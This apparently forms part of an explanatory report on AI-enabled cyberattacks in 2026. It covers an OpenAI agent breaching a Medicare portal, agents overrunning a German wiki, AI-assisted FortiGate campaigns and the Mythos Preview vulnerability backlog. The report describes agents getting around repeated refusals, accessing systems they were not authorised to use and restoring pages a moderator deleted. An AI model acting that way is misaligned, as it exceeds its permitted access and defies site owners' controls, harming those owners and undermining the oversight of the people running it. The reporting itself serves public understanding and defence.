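*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), published on September 25, the day after Albanese's announcement, raised the possibility that the agent had not needed to hack anything. Archived code from the portal directed visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent might have gone where the site sent it. If so, the government was threatening a police referral over access that its own misconfigured website had allowed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term".

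At that point, neither side had said publicly exactly what the agent did, and the details that emerged later make this explanation less convincing. OpenAI's email called the flaw a security vulnerability, and Services Australia's tests confirmed that there was one. An open entry point explains how the agent reached the service, but a visitor requesting a table of statistics that way should not be able to read the server's program files or create new ones. Albanese also said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. After repeated refusals, a human researcher would normally stop, or email the agency and ask.

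Services Australia is responsible for the portal's fault, and OpenAI is responsible for its agent's unauthorized access. Both were also slow to notice. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, who considered this the main lesson. He argued that if one of the best-resourced AI companies could not see its agent probing somebody else's system at the time, other organizations should assume that they can't see what their agents do either, unless they monitor them specifically.

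OpenAI has accepted a good part of the blame. It apologized on September 29 for the breach and for its slow response, and promised an Australian task force. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that a week later the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again, this time to a parliamentary committee, and set out new internal measures.

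Legal responsibility is harder to assign. The Associated Press reported in November that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and according to the Guardian, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Computer crime laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and no one has shown that any person intended this. The review's eighth recommendation is that officials address this gap by considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

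There is a good practical case for placing much of the duty on developers, because OpenAI could have restricted or monitored one agent more easily than the owners of every old website could have prepared for it. But such a duty only works on companies that Australian law can reach and that try to comply. A thief, or a foreign intelligence service using its own AI model, could have exploited the same flaw and would not have reported it. Services Australia would therefore have had to repair the portal however strictly the law treated OpenAI.

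### The abandoned wiki

A few weeks before the Medicare break-in, other OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a small German website where software developers had once shared notes. Visitors could edit the site, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes the takeover, based on a report by researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

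The agents made their first successful edit on May 24 and stopped on June 22. In that time they left roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, or about 570 a day, on a site that had averaged two edits a year. They were working on timed web research tasks and used the wiki to pass answers to one another. When a moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, the agents put up backups. Visits from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, apparently by a person, first appeared in the site's records on June 21, and the editing ended a day later. This suggests that someone at the company had found out, but it doesn't prove it.

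Outsiders again learned of the incident late. The researchers published their report on September 4. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company explained that it had historically treated misalignment, or AI behaviour that developers did not intend, as a matter for research papers. It had handled the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. It treated the wiki as a research matter, and said in September that it would publish rules for reporting such cases.

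DSEwiki differs from the Medicare portal in that the agents did not need to exploit a software flaw to post on it. Wikis are meant to be openly edited, which is safe as long as regular visitors outnumber vandals and clean up after them. DSEwiki had lost its regular visitors years earlier but still allowed open editing, which did no harm while hardly anyone else came either. The known damage was modest, mainly a moderator's time and a site full of machine-written pages. The owners could have prevented it by making the wiki read-only, which would have meant losing about two edits a year. No equivalent fix for the Medicare portal would cause so little disruption, because people still use it.

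### Harm without a motive

Both sites were protected partly because they held nothing to steal. Their value to a thief was approximately zero under the formula Carlini and colleagues proposed for profit-seeking attacks, and no fall in the cost of breaking in would have changed that.

It did not protect them from agents, because an agent's task determines which sites it visits. Few people both need figures on medical spending and can break into a server, but OpenAI had given a research task to software with some of an intruder's skills. People usually predict where attackers will go by asking what they would gain. This would not have led anyone to the Medicare statistics portal or to DSEwiki, even though the agent could fairly be called an attacker, since it kept trying after the portal refused it.

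The number of runs also matters. OpenAI's review covered billions of them. If one agent run in 100 million ended with the agent breaking into somebody else's system, a rate invented here for illustration, two billion runs would produce 20 break-ins. A company could test an agent thousands of times without seeing one.

Both incidents involved agents from a single developer, and the agent in Australia ran without the safeguards of a public model, so they are a poor guide to how often the agents that ordinary customers use will do something similar. Marles said the order to retire old systems was aimed at inadvertent threats as well as deliberate ones. To guard against inadvertent threats, a department would do better to rank its systems by whether an agent might visit them during an ordinary task than by the value of what they hold. Public statistics systems would then come near the top.

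## Firewalls with weak passwords: the 2026 FortiGate break-ins

Early in 2026, a criminal of modest skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Unlike OpenAI's agent, this attacker had an obvious motive, since the break-ins looked like preparation for extortion. The main source is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's threat intelligence team on the blog of its cloud computing business, AWS. The team dated the campaign from January 11 to February 18 and thought one Russian-speaking person or a small group was behind it.

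The devices were FortiGate firewalls, made by the security company Fortinet. A firewall controls which traffic can pass between an organization's network and the internet. Many FortiGates also let staff connect to that network from home.

### Three old weaknesses

An administrator changes a FortiGate's settings by logging in to a management page with a name and password. On the firewalls in this campaign, anyone on the internet could reach that page, the password was weak or commonly used, and logging in did not require a second factor, such as a code from the administrator's phone. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in FortiGate software.

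Security specialists have warned about all three weaknesses for years. An administrator can usually fix them without buying anything, by blocking access to the management page from the public internet, choosing a unique password and turning on two-factor authentication. Any one of these fixes would probably have kept this attacker out.

AWS did not explain why so many owners had done none of them. Companies that run IT for other organizations may be part of the reason. Some of the compromised devices were in clusters that suggested a single such company or one large network. A contractor with dozens of clients has good reason to want access from outside, and if it sets up every client's firewall in the same careless way, it exposes all of them. The clusters also mean that the 600 devices belonged to fewer than 600 organizations.

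A firewall's settings include passwords and a description of the network behind it, so a weak login could expose more than the firewall. In several organizations, the attacker then copied the complete database of staff credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers. AWS saw this as possible preparation for ransomware, because a victim who can restore the files has less reason to pay. AWS did not report that any ransomware followed.

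### What AI supplied

The attacker was also careless about security and left attack plans, victims' details and program code unencrypted on a server that anyone could access. Investigators usually have to guess how an attacker used AI from the results of the attack, but here they could read the attacker's own files.

The evidence showed that the attacker relied on AI at every stage and used services from at least two companies. The attacker used one service to write most of the software and draw up plans, and a second for help when stuck inside a particular network. According to AWS, the amount of custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. The software was poor and failed in unusual situations, but it was good enough for easy targets. AWS compared the operation to an assembly line that lets less skilled workers produce at scale.

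The attacker got in by trying common passwords on login pages, which criminals were doing with ordinary programs long before large language models existed. When a target had installed its patches or closed off the relevant services, the attacker generally failed and went elsewhere. The attacker described one victim's key systems as "well-protected". Cybersecurity Dive noted in its summary of the findings that the attacker struggled to adapt when plans met resistance, for example by working out why an attempt had failed. The AI services gave technically accurate instructions, but the attacker still had to notice when those instructions did not fit the target.

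The campaign therefore mainly shows that AI can reduce the human labour an attack requires. Six hundred devices in 39 days is about 15 a day, and every network behind them was different. Ordinary software could probably have guessed the passwords. Sorting the results and deciding what to do next in each network would have taken many hours of semi-skilled work, and AI did much of it. AWS judged that a campaign of this scale would previously have required a significantly larger and more skilled team. This is an experienced team's opinion, since nobody has data on a comparable campaign without AI. Carrier Management (2026) recalled that only a year earlier, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had called a hacker's use of its technology against at least 17 organizations "unprecedented".

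Other beginners have had similar success. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice had breached 14 companies while AI agents did the legwork. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, described a lone hacker in Ethiopia, apparently the same person, and another who broke into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. Both struggled to make money from their access. Uren also described an extortion program run entirely by a language model. It locked victims' files but kept no key, so nobody could restore them. The payment address in its ransom note was an example from Bitcoin's documentation.

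As with Herley's stolen bank passwords, getting the money was still the hard part. But a company can lose its files for good even if the criminal makes no money.

### Whether ordinary hygiene would have been enough

AWS concluded that "strong security fundamentals" are powerful defences against attackers who use AI. These fundamentals, often called hygiene, are sound passwords, second factors, prompt patching and no unnecessary exposure to the internet. AWS sells security services, some of which its report recommends, but most of its advice would take a FortiGate owner time but no money. The conclusion is convincing for this campaign because the attacker's notes describe failing against organizations that had done the basics.

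It is less clear that good security hygiene would have been enough to stop FortiBleed, a much larger campaign against the same kind of device. On June 18, 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warned of leaked credentials for about 74,000 Fortinet devices. According to the headline of one report it linked to, that was half of the Fortinet devices facing the internet. The count had reached 86,644 by the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is more than 140 times the number in the winter campaign, but the winter figure counts firewalls known to have been broken into, while this one counts devices for which criminals had a working password. Both groups of attackers appear to be Russian-speaking, but that is not enough to connect them.

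Help Net Security's *What the Fortibleed campaign means for organizations running FortiGate firewalls* reports that these attackers, too, used AI throughout the operation, in the form of an agent made for legitimate security testing. But they were experienced. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked*, a summary of the security company's investigation, links the campaign to two established ransomware groups, Lynx and INC. Uren thinks the groups use AI to hack more often because fewer victims now pay.

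Many of the passwords were as weak as those in the winter. According to SOCRadar data reported by The Hacker News, 63% of the compromised accounts were generic administrator accounts or ones built into Fortinet's system. Fortinet maintained that customers who followed best practice were already safe. But ITPro's *Passwords nicked for nearly 74,000 Fortinet devices* also quotes Hudson Rock, a security company that studied the campaign, which argued that the attackers' methods went "beyond simple credential reuse".

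Fortinet has an interest in blaming its customers' passwords, but it believed that the attackers were partly reusing credentials from earlier incidents. SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign* reports that those incidents involved three flaws in Fortinet's login service. A customer could therefore have chosen a strong password and lost it through Fortinet's flaws. Installing the patch afterwards would have repaired the software, but the stolen password would have kept working until somebody changed it. A second authentication factor would probably have stopped anyone who had only the password.

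Patching mattered as well. In September, the U.S. Coast Guard and FBI's *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026) warned ports and shipping companies that state-backed attackers were getting into these devices with guessed or stolen passwords, then exploiting known software flaws to go further. The alert's checklist includes replacing devices that Fortinet no longer supports, which does cost money.

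So basic security hygiene would have been enough for nearly everyone in the winter campaign and probably for most of the FortiBleed victims, if it included changing passwords after somebody else's breach. But organizations may not practise it. AWS published its warning and a list of free fixes four months before FortiBleed became public, yet criminals still had working passwords for tens of thousands of devices. In October, the FBI and the Secret Service were still urging owners to reset their passwords (Greig, 2026, *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*).

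The winter attacker moved on from better-defended networks to weaker ones, so a company that fixed its firewall partly shifted the risk to a company that had not. For each owner, the repair provides a lot of protection for little effort. We know less about what attackers would do if every owner made it, because they would then have a reason to put their effort into harder attacks.

Attackers with a working password still have work to do before they can collect a ransom. Greig reports that the FortiBleed attackers sorted their stolen credentials partly by the victims' revenue, sold some of the access and used the rest themselves. The campaign involved more than 86,000 devices, and ransomware is known to have hit at least 12 organizations. The true number of victims may be a good deal higher, since companies often keep quiet, but the gap suggests that the criminals had access to far more devices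 than they had time to exploit or buyers for. If AI also reduces the work in these later steps, many more owners of those devices could face ransom demands.

### Attacks since the summer

On November 13, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a freely available program that connects to a large language model and carries out much of a break-in by itself. Its developer had presented it as a security testing tool and withdrew it in October, but copies are still circulating. *FBI warning* (Hays Post, 2026), which reproduces the alert, says that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many organizations at once, and that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one group used Artex to target more than 200 organizations in 11 days.

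These attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. In South Korea, attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) attributes the breaches largely to weak security, including missing two-factor authentication. Barracuda, which sells security products, had stopped working with a supplier but never revoked a credential for the supplier's service, and criminals using Artex found it. This was another stale permission, though it belonged to software instead of a member of staff.

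In a third case, attackers breached ConnectWise, whose products other companies use to manage their IT, and from there tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. TechSpot says the attackers reached these systems, but the FBI's text mentions only attempted sign-ins. Even a customer with perfect passwords could still have faced an intruder who came in through a supplier it had good reason to trust. Its remaining protection would have been to limit what the supplier could do.

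Faster attacks make prevention more valuable. Artex produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which should make it easy to detect, but John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that thieves may only need to take what they want before anyone stops them. He also said some firms that help victims recover were turning away cases. An organization that keeps a weak password because it expects its analysts to spot intruders is relying on them to do so within a few hours, possibly at night.

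By the spring, at least one group of attackers was trying to depend less on poorly protected targets. In May, Google announced the first case it had identified of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to use a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped develop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit was meant to bypass the second login factor in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale. Turning on the second factor, the standard advice after the winter campaign, would not have protected that tool's users against it. The criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them, and Google told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw.

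The wider record shows more clearly that attackers are depending less on human labour. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a running list of published cases, contains 80 attacks from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to November 17. It classes AI as having done attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 attacks (16%) and 79 of the 2026 attacks (45%). The list includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so some of the increase may come from greater interest in the subject. It also does not measure how well defended the victims were.

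Most of the criminal campaigns that officials have described in detail still began with a weak password, a missing second factor or a forgotten credential. This is only weak evidence that the attackers were incapable of harder attacks, because a criminal who wants money has little reason to try them when tens of thousands of firewalls are open to anyone with the password. The strongest AI models have also since broken into well-defended networks in tests.

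## Old flaws in widely used software and the queue of fixes

A strong password and a second login factor stop an intruder who guesses passwords, but they may not help if the software behind the login page has a flaw. Such flaws can be very old. Early in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that an attacker could have used to crash machines over a network. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the flaw was 27 years old. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

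OpenBSD is open source, and many capable programmers have read its code. The programmers' saying that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow works well for bugs that annoy people. But a security flaw often does nothing until somebody sends the program an input that no ordinary user would send, so nobody complains or investigates. Programmers also mostly read the part of a program they are about to change, to learn how it works. A flaw may arise from two parts written years apart, each of which looks correct by itself. When code has run without trouble for 20 years, reviewers with limited time understandably look at newer code instead.

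Searching for flaws is slow, specialized work. The researcher has to understand a large program, guess where it might fail and test the guess, which is usually wrong. Few people can do this, which limited both attackers and software makers. A language model can read all of the code, including the dull parts, reread it as often as someone will pay for, and run the program to check its guesses.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

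Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, on April 7, 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in that software before other people had a similar model. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, with some in every major operating system and web browser. At that point 99% were still unfixed, and Anthropic had not reported how many had been confirmed.

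The model's security ability came from its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, as Anthropic had not trained it for security. Every leading AI company is trying to improve its models in those same areas, so Anthropic was unlikely to be the only company with such a model for long.

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. About three in ten of the real flaws were therefore less severe than the model had rated them.

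Repairs were far behind. The table follows the open-source part of the project, for which Anthropic publishes a running count.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that Anthropic knew to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

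Coopersmith (2026) relayed the May figures for reports and patches to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Critics have argued over the last row. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed on November 2. That was 15 more than in early September, while the list of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, called this "a staggering failure". But the ledger is clearly incomplete. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck itself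 had counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in public records, about twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. VulnCheck also suspects that an error inflates the number marked as reported. If so, the patched share is higher than the table suggests.

The count also leaves out a large part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checked the criticism against Anthropic's own figures, pointed out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly fix flaws in their own products without these appearing in the ledger. The table therefore mainly describes the backlog of open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Even by the most favourable figure, about seven in eight of the flaws reported to them had no confirmed patch.

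### Results from other laboratories and software makers

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a similar level within months. In September, OpenAI gave it "Critical", the top cybersecurity rating in its own risk framework, after the model found previously unknown flaws. This rating applies when a model can independently find and exploit such flaws across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). In an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, Astra succeeded at 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category (Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

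Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These examples come from Anthropic, which sells access to its models and had an incentive to choose impressive ones.

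Counts by others support this, however. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly number before Mythos Preview. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, received patches for more than a thousand flaws in October alone, according to a speech by Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said the danger came from flaws "tolerated for far too long", which people can now find and exploit on a new scale.

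### Why fixing is slower than finding

Someone has to triage a reported flaw before it can be repaired, by reproducing it, judging how serious it is and checking whether a fix already exists. Anthropic and its outside reviewers do this for many reports before sending them. Maintainers then have to judge these reports again, alongside what Anthropic called a deluge of low-quality, AI-generated reports from other people.

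In October, Anthropic started a scanning service for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck examined the results for curl, a data transfer program included in many other products. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity, and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic, by contrast, lists 94.2% of reviewed findings as valid. The discrepancy may arise because the reviewers asked whether a bug existed, while curl's maintainers asked whether it endangered anyone. The maintainers still had to assess 25 reports to find six low-severity flaws.

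Writing a patch for a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing flaws as at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). That is plausible, since an attack has to work only once, while a patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything that other programs depend on.

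A few more reports a month can create a long queue. Suppose a volunteer project can fix two serious flaws a month and used to receive reports of one. If it now receives five, its backlog grows by three a month, or 36 in a year. A flaw reported at the end of that year will wait 18 months for a fix unless the maintainers move it ahead of others.

A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Large organizations usually test patches and then install them at set times, often at night or on weekends. Some software also reaches its users through several companies. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that could have let a criminal run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's developers fixed the flaw, but a camera or router that uses wolfSSL remains exposed until its manufacturer releases an update with the new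 version and the owner installs it.

Some equipment will never receive a fix. The manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting the model, or the device may be unable to accept updates. The owner can then only replace it, disconnect it or filter the traffic that reaches it. Such equipment is one reason the Australian government ordered its departments to retire old systems faster. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses.

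### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Software companies and researchers have long followed a convention that gives a program's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. If the patch comes sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 days after its release to give users time to install it. The convention assumes that few other people will find the same flaw in the meantime.

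Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, says the reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. VulnCheck's figures support this, although VulnCheck presented them as a criticism. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Some may be flaws that the model reported twice, but VulnCheck thinks other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, criminals could also find those flaws during the wait.

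A shorter disclosure deadline pressures manufacturers, but it does not give volunteer maintainers more time. When a maintainer misses the deadline, publishing the flaw reveals it to attackers before a patch exists.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because the patch contains clues about the flaw it repairs. According to an AP story by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported in November that criminals were using AI to study patches for these clues. Users once had some days or weeks to install a patch while attackers did this work, and they may now have much less time.

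Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, put the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at minus seven days (quoted in McAfee, 2026, *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*). The count usually starts when the flaw or its patch is published, so a negative average means that many attacks began before then. Even an organization that installed every patch within an hour would have been too late for those attacks.

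The figure makes most flaws sound more dangerous than they are, because it covers only those that somebody exploited. A few that spies used secretly for months would also lower the average considerably. Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. Prompt repair and the flaws' limited use to criminals could both explain the low number, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

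As of November 3, British officials had also seen no rise in exploitation to match the number of new flaws. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. But it added that none of the weaknesses in those attacks were new. As in the FortiGate break-ins, the criminals apparently had little need for the flaws that AI is uncovering.

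### The cost of haste

Organizations have a good reason to test patches before installing them, but faster attackers can make the wait too expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a break-in would cost a company $1 million and a faulty patch $300,000, and that a week of testing reduces the chance of installing a faulty patch from 5% to 1%. Testing would save $12,000 on average. If the chance of a break-in during that week is 0.2%, waiting costs $2,000 on average, so the company should test. If faster attackers raise the chance to 2%, waiting costs $20,000, and the company should install the patch at once, even though it will have more outages.

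A run of failures in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. The causes below are the ones that officials and companies gave.

| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, traced to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
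| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patches |

The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Microsoft's outage interrupted email and other office programs around the world. The Trump administration said it had "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them, and the companies likewise said they had no evidence of either. (Intruders did breach an unclassified CIA system around this time, but that was a separate matter.)

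The NSA outage has the clearest connection to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and officials urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency lost an internal network for classified communication. It described the outage as "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account, since installing patches is routine maintenance.

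The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, covered a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on patches for flaws found by AI. The report relied on three anonymous sources who described what members of Congress had heard. Microsoft said its failure did not stem from AI, but it did not explain what its network fix was for. Big companies have outages every month, and people look harder for a pattern after the first two or three.

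Hurried patching could still make such outages more common, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Former security officials warned of that risk in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A fix can also introduce a dormant weakness of its own, like Microsoft's "latent defect," which the company began installing in the summer and which did no noticeable harm until a later upgrade.

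### Encryption keys that are now too short

An encryption key can become a weakness as it ages, even if it never changes. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Longer numbers, measured in bits, take more computing to factor. The record for factoring a public challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

The record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice within 16 days in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896. AI coding agents helped them adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips and run it on idle machines. The AI supplied skilled engineering labour, and neither record relied on a new factoring method.

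Weis warned that many organizations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Experts have advised against keys of that length for more than a decade, so those still in use are probably mostly in old equipment and forgotten services. An administrator can replace a web server's key in minutes, but a device with a short key built in may itself have to be replaced.

### A hardened network with no known way in

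Installing every patch, closing off what isn't needed, and choosing good passwords and long keys might not be enough to protect an organization. Evidence for this comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The paper describes an attack test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

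In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had deliberately left a route that a model could find. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, on a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger controls and no planted route. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models succeeded the first time it was used in testing.

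| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest attempt, not a typical one. No human helped the models. AISI said they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its earlier test networks.

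Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automatic defences, but no staff to watch for intruders and respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

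So the test is better evidence about what happens once an intruder has a foothold, which intruders often get from a stolen password or a compromised supplier. The administrators of Zero Energy had done most of what security guides recommend, and the models, starting from a foothold, still got through every time. The test does not show that a model could break into a well-run company from outside, or stay there unnoticed.

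The lack of a security team is probably the most important condition. A median of 15.4 hours would give attentive staff a fair chance to notice an intruder if the model's activity looked suspicious, but AISI did not test whether it would. An organization with no one on duty overnight would have a much smaller chance, and at $168 an attempt, cost would hardly deter an attacker who had such a model.

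Criminals may not have a model this capable yet. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security specialists. That gives defenders time, but Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. After the AISI test, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing less also helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

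### What the same tools do for defenders

A software maker has some advantages over an attacker who uses the same model. It has the source code and the people who wrote it, and it can search a new version for flaws before anyone else sees it. One patch can also remove a flaw for every user, while an attacker has to exploit it victim by victim. If makers search all new code before release and work through the old code once, easily found flaws should become rarer. Anthropic expects this to make software far safer eventually, but considers the interim dangerous because people are finding flaws faster than they are patching them.

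Organizations that repair their own code have had better results. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws in one release of Firefox, a browser that normally updates itself. Businesses used a Claude tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In each case, the people who received the findings also had the authority and the paid staff to act on them. Open-source maintainers often lack the staff, and many companies that rely on their software contribute nothing to its upkeep.

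Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is less optimistic about the near future. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as summarized in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). One likely reason is that a criminal can tolerate far more errors than a hospital can. The hospital will want a person to approve each repair its agent proposes, so human review will become the new bottleneck.

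Most organizations write little of the software they run. However good their AI tools are, they can't repair a flaw in a supplier's product and have to wait for the patch. In the meantime, they can remove programs they no longer use and restrict what each remaining program can access. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, two-factor login and thorough logs, which help even when a patch comes late.

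The shortage of people to fix flaws has also changed what AI companies offer. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to shift support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed. In October it opened its security models to more defenders, but experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* said repair was still the bottleneck. A business that depends on a small open-source library would probably gain more by paying someone to work through the library's existing flaw reports than by searching for more flaws.

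## Pseudonymous accounts and interview transcripts that can be traced to people

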